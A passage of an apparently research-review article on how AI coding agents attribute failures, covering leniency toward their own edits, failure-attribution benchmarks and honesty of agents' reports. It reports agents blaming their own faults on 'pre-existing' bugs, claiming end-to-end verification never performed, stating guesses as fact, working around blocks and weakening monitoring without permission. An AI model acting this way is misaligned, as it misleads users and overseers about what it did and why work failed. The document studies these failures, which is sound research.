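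Their result also qualifies the finding that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, since GPT-5 is a reasoning model. The difference in tasks may explain this. Tsui's models had to recover from a planted error while solving a problem, whereas GPT-5 had to grade a patch it had already finished. Neither Tsui's models nor GPT-5 had seen a test fail. A failing test gives an agent a reason to doubt its patch, so it may then judge the patch less leniently.

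### A model's own choices taken as evidence

An agent can also overrate its own work by mistaking a choice it made for information about the world. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed this mistake in models that learn to imitate people. What people write and do often reflects knowledge that an observer lacks, so a model can learn about the world from their actions, but not from its own when it imitates them without having that knowledge.

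In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model has learned from an expert who always knew where the prize was. The model doesn't know, so it picks a box at random. If it then interprets its choice as it would interpret the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked.

Let θ be the unknown fact, a the action and o what the agent observes afterwards. An observer who watches an informed expert should believe:

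P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

An agent that chose the action without knowing θ should believe:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the right-hand side by its total over all possible values of θ gives the probability. do(a) marks an action that the agent itself chose. The second formula omits P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have acted this way. The last factor still lets the agent learn from what happens after the action.

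Suppose an agent has to connect a program to a database but does not know whether the database uses port 5432 or 6432. It considers them equally likely, guesses 6432 and writes that number in the settings file. Thirty steps later it reads the file, and the connection fails. The calculation needs three more assumptions:

- When somebody who knows the port writes the file, the number is right 95% of the time.
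- A connection to the wrong port always fails.
- A connection to the right port fails 10% of the time, because the database is down.

If the agent reads the line as if an informed colleague had written it, the probability that 6432 is right becomes:

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.095 / 0.145 ≈ 0.66

If it treats the line as its own guess, the probability becomes:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09

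In the first case the agent will probably try to restart a healthy database, and in the second it will correct the port. The mistake is easy to make because the file's contents reach the agent in a tool message, like any other information from outside. But if the database took its port from the same file, the agent's line would have determined the port, and the agent could rely on it. Ortega and colleagues point out that whether an action is evidence depends on what it can affect.

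They also simulated a gambler choosing among five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. When the simulated gambler treated its past choices as evidence, it settled on a worse machine in two of three runs. When it learned only from the payouts, it had found the best machine by the end of every run.

This analysis concerns imitation, but current agents also learn from whether their actions succeed. The mistake also matters little when later observations settle the question, for instance if the database's port appears in its log. The theory therefore identifies a risk but doesn't show how often agents make the mistake. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes failures that fit the theory, in which agents reuse tables, partial edits and hypotheses from earlier in a run as if they were correct. As the work grows, they increasingly make local patches instead of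 checking the original assumption.

### How past errors affect later ones

Mistakes in the record can also make an agent less accurate. If each step had the same probability p of success, independently of the others, the probability of completing t steps without a mistake would be pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy stays constant in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

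Researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and checked whether the model did the addition correctly on turn 100. They scored only the latest step, so a wrong total inherited from the previous turn did not count against the model.

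The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became. Larger models stayed more accurate after a long history of correct answers, and the largest were almost perfect, but increasing model size did not prevent the drop in accuracy after earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written thoughts did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. This protects against repeating a mistake, but an agent that has to find one, such as by tracing a missing key to its own rename, must look back at what it did.

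In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of ordinary runs with no failed commands, and in 6.7% of those where failed commands and their error messages filled at least 40% of the record. Difficult tasks cause both failed commands and failed runs, so this gap does not show how the record itself affects success.

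To isolate the effect of a record of failure, the researchers restarted agents from the same point in a run, with the same number of actions left. They added either one to three failed commands or neutral exchanges of the same length to the history, without changing anything in the simulated house. Success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 points with the failed commands and by 0.9 to 5.9 points with the neutral exchanges. In matched comparisons, the failed commands lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral exchanges did. The record of failure therefore does some harm in this setting, though far less than the raw gap of 33 points suggests.

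Removing the latest failed command from runs that already had one raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points. A harness for a coding agent could do the same, but the agent's failed commands often have lasting effects. For example, a command can edit two files and then stop with an error. Deleting that exchange would remove the distraction, but also the agent's only record of the edits. This problem did not arise in the ALFWorld experiment because the inserted commands had changed nothing.

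Other measurements of accumulating errors mix the effect of the record with the effect of a damaged state. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, one error makes the next much more likely. In failed runs, 58% of the mistakes in the first third were new, compared with 39% in the last third. The rest followed from earlier mistakes. Any agent working from the same broken state would probably have made some of those later mistakes too.

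Scoring can also exaggerate the effect. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) found that by the sixth step, models had lost roughly 70% of the ability they had when all earlier steps were correct. They warn that they scored each call against one fixed sequence of right answers. After a model first deviated from that sequence, the expected values depended on numbers it had never received, so it could not have recovered under this scoring.

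### Whether models recognise inserted text

Khullar and colleagues found that a model was most lenient when rating code it had really written, which raises the question of how a model could tell that the code was its own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of the AI company Anthropic asked Claude models to say the first word that came to mind when they read a sentence. He replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

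A model could reach that answer by noticing that "bread" does not fit the sentence. To test whether it also used its earlier internal state, Lindsey added the activity pattern for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the "bread" pattern after the inserted word. The model's answer therefore depended partly on a record of what it had been about to say.

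Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable. In a related test, the best models detected and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time. Later work on open models narrows the claim further. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that two large models could detect that something had been planted without knowing what it was. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that models could not tell trials with a planted concept from ordinary ones until the later stages of training, when developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Both papers test planted concepts, whereas an agent that finds a strange commit has to identify text.

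G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain a model was about each next word while it read answers to the same 20 questions from five models. Each model was most certain when reading its own answers. The effect was absent in the smallest models and grew with model size. A model can therefore respond differently to its own text without saying that it recognises the text.

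They also tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could report that text had been inserted into its answer. They asked it to name a food and explain why it was interesting, but made its answer begin with "Haggis is". Across five such topics, the model assigned a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to the verdict that somebody had supplied the opening. The researchers then replaced its stored internal representation of the question with that of a question about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The model seems to have compared the opening with what the question had led it to plan. A further test showed that this report did not depend on the internal signals of surprise and certainty they had identified earlier.

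Such a comparison with a plan would help an agent notice that someone else had written a command in its name, but it could mislead an agent looking for the cause of a failure. In the ten-step example, the agent intended only to rename a key. A check of its intentions would correctly find no plan to break the scheduler, even though the rename broke it. The agent has to check what its edit changed, regardless of what it intended.

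It is also unclear whether these abilities last through a long session. G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and older models, and they point out that an agent's record alternates its own text with large amounts of tool output. If an agent's sense of authorship depends on stored internal states, compaction might remove it too.

### From wrong claims to a broken program

In most of these experiments, the model sees the mistake itself, while an agent usually sees a symptom first. At step 8 of the example, a tool message reports a missing key in the scheduler, and the rename that caused it is in an assistant message five steps earlier. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the agent will take the error report seriously because it comes from outside, but they do not show that the agent will then treat the rename as a possible cause.

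*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials, using faults that researchers had planted in the models' tools. The models recognised that something was wrong 91.3% of the time when a tool reported an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported nonexistent problems in 26.8% of fault-free trials. Because the models had not caused these faults, the study measured whether they noticed a fault, not whether they recognised one as their own. A self-caused failure can combine the two types, as when the scheduler's error is obvious but its message does not identify the rename.

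Leniency would then lower the probability an agent assigns to its own edit being the cause. In the earlier calculation with an unreliable test, an agent began with a probability of 0.3 that its edit had broken the test, and one failure raised this to 0.81. Suppose leniency lowers the starting probability to 0.1. One failure then raises it to only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.53, or about even odds. After three straight failures, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.99, almost the same as for the unbiased agent. A lenient agent can therefore still reach the right conclusion by rerunning the test, but it may trust its edit too much to run the test at all.

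That is a reason to expect leniency to do less harm in code than in arithmetic, where the models in these experiments had only their own reasoning to rely on. But leniency could also do more harm in code, because a wrong edit stays in place until someone changes it, and the agent may read it back as though it were independent information. The fault is also harder to find. Chen and colleagues gave the agent a copy of the exact claim that was wrong, whereas an agent with a broken program would have to find the faulty edit before anyone could present it under another label.

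There is little direct evidence from agents. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, on which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising external ones. According to *SecondChance* (2026), that benchmark and similar ones use mostly artificial errors in tool calls. Attributing an artificial error to the agent tests the effect of that label, as in Tsui's experiment, but may miss the extra leniency that Khullar and colleagues found towards code a model had actually written.

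Caution is also needed because the experiments that changed the apparent author used mostly models from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5 among the newest. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash only in their comparison of runs with and without errors. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of ALFWorld runs without an error and 33.3% of runs with one, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the errors from the difficulty of the tasks. The results for reasoning models suggest that newer agents will more often correct a planted error in their own work. GPT-5's ratings of its own patches give less reason to expect that these agents will judge their finished work as strictly as someone else's.

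## Finding the responsible step in a long record

Even an agent that judges its own edits strictly has to find the edit that caused the fault. Researchers study this ability through failure attribution, in which a model reads the record of a failed run and names the responsible step. The model usually did not produce the run, so these studies measure how well models find the responsible step but provide little evidence about whether agents are lenient towards their own work.

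### The task and its scoring

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state the usual definition. Let Z(τ) be the outcome of a trajectory τ, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a failed trajectory, one replaces the action at step t with a correct one, keeps everything before it, and lets the system continue from there. If the new run succeeds, step t is a decisive error. The target is the earliest decisive error:

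t* = min {t : correcting step t changes Z from 0 to 1}

A model's accuracy is the share of failed runs in which it names exactly t*.

If a hidden test checks that the scheduler in the ten-step example still allows jobs 120 seconds, the run fails. Either a complete rename at step 3 or a correct repair at step 9 would have made it pass. The target is step 3 because it comes first.

Definitions differ on how the run continues after a step is corrected. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) assume that the remaining steps go right. Taken literally, this would make an early mistake decisive even if the agent repaired it two steps later, so their annotators set aside repaired mistakes. Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or 7.6 per run. Excluding the 50 critical errors, agents repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end and 7% had no effect. A model that finds a mistake has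 therefore probably not found the cause of the failure.

A random guess at the responsible step in a run of n steps is right with probability 1/n, but guessing the same position every time can do much better. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step was right for 67% to 96% of the failures in three sets of customer-service runs. Most of those agents had given up, and the labelling rule counted the point of giving up as the decisive step.

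Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for an action that made the goal unreachable. They found one in only 11% of 596 failed customer-service runs and 7.6% of 198 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified. The low figure for code is unsurprising because an agent can usually reverse an edit. It does not measure how often edits cause failures, since a reversible edit can still cause one, as the rename in the example did.

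### Three ways to read the log

The first benchmark for this task was Who&When, which *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by systems of cooperating agents, with labels for the responsible agent and step. The original accuracies were 25.5% for systems that an algorithm had assembled and 8.8% for systems that people had built by hand. Its creators compared three ways of using a model as the reader:

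- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names a step.
- Step by step: the model goes through the log in order and decides at each step whether the decisive error has occurred.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again.

All three methods do badly on long logs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, in which the error typically came 48 steps before the end. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy was 7.6% when reading the whole log at once, 5.3% when going step by step and 3.4% when using binary search. The same model reached at least 30% with each method on Who&When, whose runs average 22 steps. The tasks in the two benchmarks also differ, so length may not explain the whole drop.

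In one of the long runs, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as if they were totals for two nights. Later steps included several budget checks and a correction to a different arithmetic mistake, but the hotel total stayed wrong. To find the responsible step, a model that reads the whole log at once has to connect one early record with a pricing rule and the final plan, while many other steps discuss the same budget.

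Reading the record step by step requires the model to recognise an error before seeing its consequences. The rename looks complete until the scheduler's test fails. If the model stops at the first error it flags, it can also end the search too soon, at a slip that the agent later repairs.

Binary search is like `git bisect`, but with no test to identify the bad half. The model has to guess from the text, and the most visible trouble often comes long after its cause. Narrowing 156 steps to one takes seven or eight decisions, all of which must be right. If the decisions were independent, an accuracy of 3.4% would mean the model chose the correct half only about 63% of the time.

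### Narrowing the search

Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy on their benchmark to 24.1% with a method that collects and checks candidate steps before choosing one. A model summarises each segment of the log and proposes candidates, and the program retrieves their original text. The model then checks whether each candidate introduced the error or only carried out a faulty earlier instruction. On a subset of 200 runs, the method reached 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

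In TrajDebug, a method by Qi and colleagues, a model has to support each suspected error by quoting both the agent's mistaken statement or action and the instruction or earlier result that it contradicts. The model then groups related errors, checks whether the agent repaired them, and looks for their effect on the outcome. On 86 failed runs from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long coding tasks, TrajDebug found the critical step in 24.4%. The best of seven models reading the whole log found it in 17.4%, a difference of only six runs. On 400 customer-service runs, TrajDebug's 52.8% was practically the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 52.5%.

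Requiring quotations reduces unfounded accusations, but it could cause TrajDebug to miss the rename. TrajDebug checks each step for errors using only the record up to that step. At step 3 the agent had not yet opened the scheduler, so nothing in the record contradicted its edit.

Working backward from the symptom would suit that case better. *CodeTracer*'s annotators started from a failing test, looked for the step that produced the error, and repeated the process until they found no earlier mistake. The tool organises the log by changes of state. Models had F1 scores of 16% to 19% on raw logs, and the tool raised these to between 46% and 48%. With GPT-5 it also used about half as many tokens. Even with this structure, GPT-5 scored 53% on easy runs but only 40% on hard ones.

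Some methods examine a model's internal activity while it reads the log, without asking it for a verdict. They have to deal with the fact that later steps often look worse than the mistake behind them. In a run described by Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and then made a series of failed attempts to recover. Their method, SOAP, gives each step a suspicion score S and adds part of the suspicion from later steps that depend on it:

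new score = S + γB

B is a weighted average of the later steps' scores. The weights come from the model's attention, which indicates how strongly each later step draws on the earlier one. The number γ, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the correction. Suppose a rename scores 0.5 and a failed repair at the end of the run scores 0.9. If the repair is the only later step that depends on the rename and γ is 0.5, the rename's new score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The repair keeps its score of 0.9 because nothing follows it, so SOAP identifies the rename as the responsible step.

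SOAP reached 47.6% on the algorithm-assembled part of Who&When and 34.5% on the hand-built part. The second figure comes from only 29 test runs. SOAP learns its scores without labels for individual steps, but the researchers used labelled runs to choose settings such as γ.

OAT, a method from Yeh and colleagues, trains only on successful runs. It learns how a model's internal representation normally changes from step to step, then flags steps in a failed run that depart from that pattern. It needs just 100 training runs and is at least 200 times faster than prompting a large model. In Yeh and colleagues' own tests, it identified sets of faulty steps better than the models they prompted. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues required it to name a single decisive step, it was correct 16.7% and 10.1% of the time on the two parts of Who&When, about as often as always guessing a fixed position. That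 comparison is somewhat unfair to OAT, which was designed to find every contributing error.

Learning from successful runs also has a limit, because a mistaken step need not look unusual. Renaming a setting is an ordinary step in many successful runs, but here it was a mistake because the scheduler used the old name.

The table below compares strong recent accuracies with random guessing. The random rates are lower bounds calculated from average run length. The 51.6% in the first row is the best published result that Naagarajan and Streif cite.

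| Benchmark | Average steps | Chance level | Strong recent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, assembled by an algorithm | 9 | Random: at least 11%; always the first step: 16% | 51.6% |
| Who&When, built by hand | 52 | Random: at least 2%; always the last step: 12% | 34.5% |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | 29 | Random: at least 3% | 52.8% |
| TrajErrBench, SWE-bench Pro | 120 | Random: at least 0.8% | 24.4% |
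| LongRCA Bench, all runs | 156 | Random: at least 0.6% | 24.1% |

Qi and colleagues built the TrajErrBench benchmark to test TrajDebug. All the accuracies are far above chance, but on the long runs even good methods usually name the wrong step. Part of the difficulty is that annotators often disagree about which step to label, so a model can be marked wrong for a defensible answer. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators marked the same run, they chose the same step in 40% of cases and differed by more than 20 steps in 38%.

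### Labels made by injecting an error

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by creating failures with a known origin. The researchers replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inject an error there and let the run continue. They made 12,326 failed runs this way. The original run shows that success was possible from the same point, which human annotators usually have to assume.

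The drawback is that an injected error may be recognisable from its wording alone. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game for 30 steps. GPT-4.1 found the injected error in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. A random guess would succeed in 3.3%. But a simple classifier that scored each step separately by its words found the error every time.

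That classifier could not have compared one step with another. In one run, the agent says it is ready to put a book in place, although an earlier step shows that it never found the book. To recognize the mistake, a reader has to connect the two steps. The classifier succeeded because the injected errors had a characteristic wording.

The agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the injected error, which was an accidental clue to the error's location. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both scored nearly 100%. When the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9. The lower scores of the models not trained on the labels are therefore better evidence of an ability to diagnose runs than the trained models' near-perfect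 scores.

Training on artificial failures can help with natural ones. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on labels from replay and injected faults. On the natural failures in Who&When, the model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18%.

### Testing whether the diagnosis repairs the run

Researchers don't need labels if they apply the proposed correction and see whether the run succeeds. Ma and colleagues turned 18% to 28% of failed trials into successes this way on one agent system. But an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) therefore compare each corrected run with one restarted from the same point with the agent's original action unchanged.

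They used a simulated online shop where small models handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The program restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

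causal repair = (success rate with the replacement) − (success rate with the original action)

In one run, the agent sent a customer an email that lacked required information. Several models rewrote the email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, up from one of five with the original email, for a score of +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. The agent then succeeded in none of the continuations, down from three of five with the original refund, for a score of −60 points.

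Over 62 failed runs, the 13 diagnosing models averaged between +32.3 and +51.3 points. Grok 4.7 had the highest average, but no difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Restarting at a random step with the original action scored −0.6, consistent with a true value of zero. The agent still succeeded in 27.7% of those restarts, and without this control, researchers could mistake that luck for good diagnosis.

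This method tests a counterfactual judgement by its consequences, but it doesn't require the model to find the origin of the fault. Making the agent read something it had skipped improved success by 41 points on average, almost as much as redoing the faulty action. At step 9 of the scheduler example, a diagnosing model could replace the fallback with a command that lists recent changes to the settings file. If the agent then found its rename and completed it, the diagnosis would earn full credit without naming step 3.

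Older tests of causal reasoning don't require a model to search through a log. CLadder, from 2023, contains yes-or-no questions about small causal systems, including what would have happened if something had been different. Random guessing gets about half of them right. In Corr2Cause, from the same year, a model reads which variables correlate and must decide whether a causal claim follows. Models trained on Corr2Cause did well on familiar wording but much worse when researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions.

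A high score on CLadder would show that a model can work out the consequences of a causal structure described to it. In the scheduler example, the hard part for the agent is discovering that both modules read the same key. Anyone who knows that can easily see what the rename did.

### Judging an unfinished run

The reader of a finished log knows that the run failed and can see what followed each step. An agent partway through its task has neither advantage, but it may have an error message that names a missing key, and it can run the tests with and without its edit. A score for finding the responsible step in a finished log therefore doesn't directly measure the agent's chance of finding its own mistake.

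AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, comes closer to the agent's position because the model sees the run one turn at a time and has to say whether an error has occurred and where. GPT-4.1 identified the right turn the first time it reported an error in 50.3% of 163 failed runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 60.7%. Always choosing the fourth turn would have been right in 25.8%. Both models scored 54.5% on the 55 runs with natural errors, so their success did not depend on the wording of injected errors.

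Canale and Soulis compared hindsight with live judgement on the same failed runs. In the live version, a supervising model saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before the agent carried it out. The supervisor could replace one action per run and did not know whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's average effect fell from +45.2 points with hindsight to +30.6 live. Three other models showed no detectable difference between hindsight and live judgement.

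GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read something, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. So hindsight mattered for one of the four models. Even the live version gave the supervisor help that an ordinary agent lacks, because the program stopped at every risky action for the supervisor to make a decision. The supervisor was also judging another model's work.

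Compaction makes it harder for an agent to find the step that caused a fault. Zhang and colleagues' method and TrajDebug both use summaries to search a long log, but they check the original text before identifying the responsible step. After compaction, an agent may have only the summary, which may not mention the rename.

In Xu and Gao's experiment, removing the agent's written reasoning from the text-game runs lowered the three untrained models' scores by 42 to 46 points. The drop would probably be smaller for natural failures, because the injected errors showed mainly in the reasoning. In a coding run, the edit itself would still be visible if the summary or the Git history preserved it.

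### The agent's mistake or a fault in the environment

In these attribution benchmarks, the correct answer is always a step of the run, so the reader never has to consider whether the fault existed before the agent started, which is the main uncertainty at step 8 of the scheduler example.

Benchmarks that plant faults in the environment have the opposite limitation. *Executable Ground Truth*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, introduces TraceRoot, which gives an agent a service that is already broken. The agent reads the logs and edits the source code, and a program then checks the repair by reproducing the incident. Three reasoning models repaired all five incidents, while three models without reasoning each repaired one, mostly because they never finished.

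*TRACE* (2026) plants faults in the files that guide an agent. In one example, an instruction file allows ordinary processing for invoices under $50,000, although the current policy sets the limit at $25,000. The agent then sends a $45,000 invoice to the wrong department. An agent that always blamed its surroundings would be right about every planted fault, but it would also have blamed the scheduler for the missing key.

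In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), Hu, Shukla and Huang study coding agents' failures on benchmark tasks. A judge has to decide whether the agent made a mistake or the task was defective, for instance because of an unclear description, an unreliable test or a broken environment. Their system, AutoTriage, lets the judge run code and tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment.

The κ score measures agreement with human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox, reached 0.833, compared with 0.929 between the annotators. Weaker judges too often attributed the agent's failures to the task, giving plausible defences of the agent instead of looking for its mistake.

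These judges may have blamed the task because a defect there is easier to argue for. A judge can point to any vague sentence or strict test, but to hold the agent responsible it has to find the actual mistake. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the judges were protecting their own work, which the study doesn't show, since they were reviewing finished runs. An agent at step 8 may also favor the easier explanation. It can call the missing key an old scheduler bug without searching, but it has to find the rename to explain the fault correctly.

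Sandbox access helped some judges more than others. Running code helps only if the model chooses a test that can distinguish between the possible explanations, such as a baseline comparison.

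## What agents say about the cause

At the end of the ten-step example, the agent tells the user that it has fixed a bug in the scheduler. The agent is wrong about the cause, and a user who believes it has no reason to look at the agent's rename.

### Two opposite errors

An agent makes a false denial when it attributes a fault it caused to something else. It may call a new test failure "pre-existing", blame an unreliable test, or say that a tool or interface is broken. The faulty edit then usually stays in place. The opposite error is a false acceptance, in which the agent takes the blame for a fault that came from elsewhere and may remove correct work as a result.

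| Actual cause | Agent blames its own action | Agent blames something else |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's earlier action | Correct acceptance | False denial |
| Something else | False acceptance | Correct denial |

Suppose an agent works on 20 failures and caused 12 of them. It admits to causing 8 and blames older code for the other 4. It also blames itself for 2 of the 8 failures it did not cause. Its false denial rate is 4/12, or 33%, and its false acceptance rate is 2/8, or 25%. It tells the user ten times that something else was at fault, and four of those claims are wrong. An agent that never blamed itself would have a false acceptance rate of zero but a false denial rate of 100%, so the two rates need to be read together.

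Each cell of the table combines the actual cause of a fault with what the agent said about it, and most studies establish only one of the two. BOBA and SWE-Maintain show which failures came from the agent's own code, but the agents never saw those failures and so said nothing about them. Studies of agents' reports record what agents say, but usually don't establish what caused the fault. Some cells have individual cases, such as one in ANTE where an agent correctly denied causing 13 network errors. Researchers do not appear to have published a rate for either error.

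### Claims that a failure was already there

"Pre-existing" can refer to the bug or to the failure. In the sales-report example, an agent would be right to call the bug in `mean` pre-existing but wrong to say the test was already failing. An agent that has not run the test on the untouched code should say that it doesn't know whether the failure is new.

Other excuses need their own checks. For example, before an agent reports that a button on a website is broken, it should make sure that its click landed on the button.

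Agents sometimes report faults in other people's software without testing for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes a session in which Claude helped look for bugs in a new feature for storing credentials. Claude suspected that the feature could confuse two tokens with the same name. It opened a test session but did nothing in it, then wrote in its findings that one customer's requests could use another customer's credentials. When the user asked for proof, Claude found that the test session was empty and admitted that it had never checked.

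An agent can also play down a fault while correctly stating its origin. In another of Anthropic's tests, models had to analyse data with existing code that contained a planted flaw or mishandled the data. One script counted users with no recorded age as 0 years old. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the average and told the user. Mythos 5 also noticed the zeros and explained that they lowered the average, but it called them a convention of the script and kept them. It was right that the zeros came from the existing code, but its description could have led the user to mistake a bug for a design decision.

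### Naming a problem and proceeding anyway

An agent can identify a problem in its reasoning and then act as though the problem were settled. Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) named and defined this pattern in *Strained Coherence*. The agent must explicitly state a conflict and then take an action that does not resolve it. Gathering more information, arguing for one side or revising the plan would count as resolving the conflict.

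In one of their examples, an agent had to reconstruct a network of causes from data, knowing that no arrow should point to a node called U. Its algorithm returned two arrows pointing to U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the rule, then reversed the arrows without investigating why the algorithm had got them from the data. The network now fit the rule, but the run failed. The fallback at step 9 of the scheduler example would be similar if the agent had first written that its rename removed the key.

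Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read complete runs from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and quote each stated conflict together with the action that followed. They then compared how often flagged and unflagged runs failed:

| Agent's model | Flagged runs that failed | Other runs that failed | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15 of 16 (94%) | 13 of 28 (46%) | 0.003 |
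| Gemma4-31B | 9 of 12 (75%) | 17 of 31 (55%) | 0.31 |

The difference for Gemma could easily be chance. Part of the reason may be that 13 of the Gemma runs contained no written reasoning, so the judge had nothing to flag.

The Qwen result is also less specific than it looks. Pandya and colleagues counted words such as "but", "however" and "wait", and of the 16 Qwen runs with the most such words, 14 failed, one fewer than among the runs the judge flagged. Among the third of Qwen runs with the least written reasoning, flagged runs failed less often than unflagged ones. In failed runs, the first flag typically came more than four-fifths of the way through, so it may often be a symptom of a run that was already going badly.

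Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that they showed the flags predict failure but did not show that the judge correctly identifies strained coherence. Their definition of strained coherence covers any stated conflict, including one between two tool outputs, and they did not separate out the faults that agents had caused. The study therefore gives examples of agents acting against what they had just written, but it does not measure how often agents recognise that they caused a fault and ignore it.

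### How often reports mislead

In 2026, researchers searched 8,600 real coding sessions for misleading reports. The sessions came from the public dataset SWE-chat and from the researchers' own use of agents. They counted a report as overselling if it would make a user think the work was more complete or better tested than the record supported. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued the opposite side of every case marked severe. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, and severe cases of an agent weakening review or monitoring without permission occurred in 1.9%.

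Under this rubric, an agent that calls a failure pre-existing without checking would probably count as overselling. But a case does not count as severe if the agent had some basis for its mistaken belief. An agent that misread a test log and honestly blamed older code would not be counted in the 1.8%, so that figure may leave out many false denials.

Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 by its own staff. Claude searched the records for clear mistakes and grouped them. Anthropic published an example from each of five groups:

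| Problem | Cases | Share of the 886 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it was not | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an instruction or a required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In an example from the second group, Claude rebuilt a workflow for a revenue report and told the user it had verified it end to end. It had checked the structure and the types but had never run the workflow. The user ran it and immediately got an error. Claude then admitted that it had skipped the run. This honestly explained why Claude had missed the fault, but it didn't explain what in the workflow had caused it.

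### Whether summaries disclose failures

Anthropic also tested whether models disclose failures in their summaries. It gave each model the record of a coding session with clear signs of trouble, such as failing tests or missing features, and asked for a summary. Some requests were neutral, while others began by praising the work. Anthropic chose records in which the original model had misled the user, to make a dishonest summary more likely.

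Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did so much less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a commentary on the system card, reports rates of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

These rates measure whether the models disclosed a failure, not whether they correctly explained its cause. In the scheduler example, an agent that blamed the failed scheduler test on an old bug would have disclosed the failure but misled the user about its cause. The models were also summarising another model's work, so the rates would not reflect any extra leniency towards their own.

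The system cards for two later models list no such test. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. An agent that does this could name a cause for a failure before it has good evidence.

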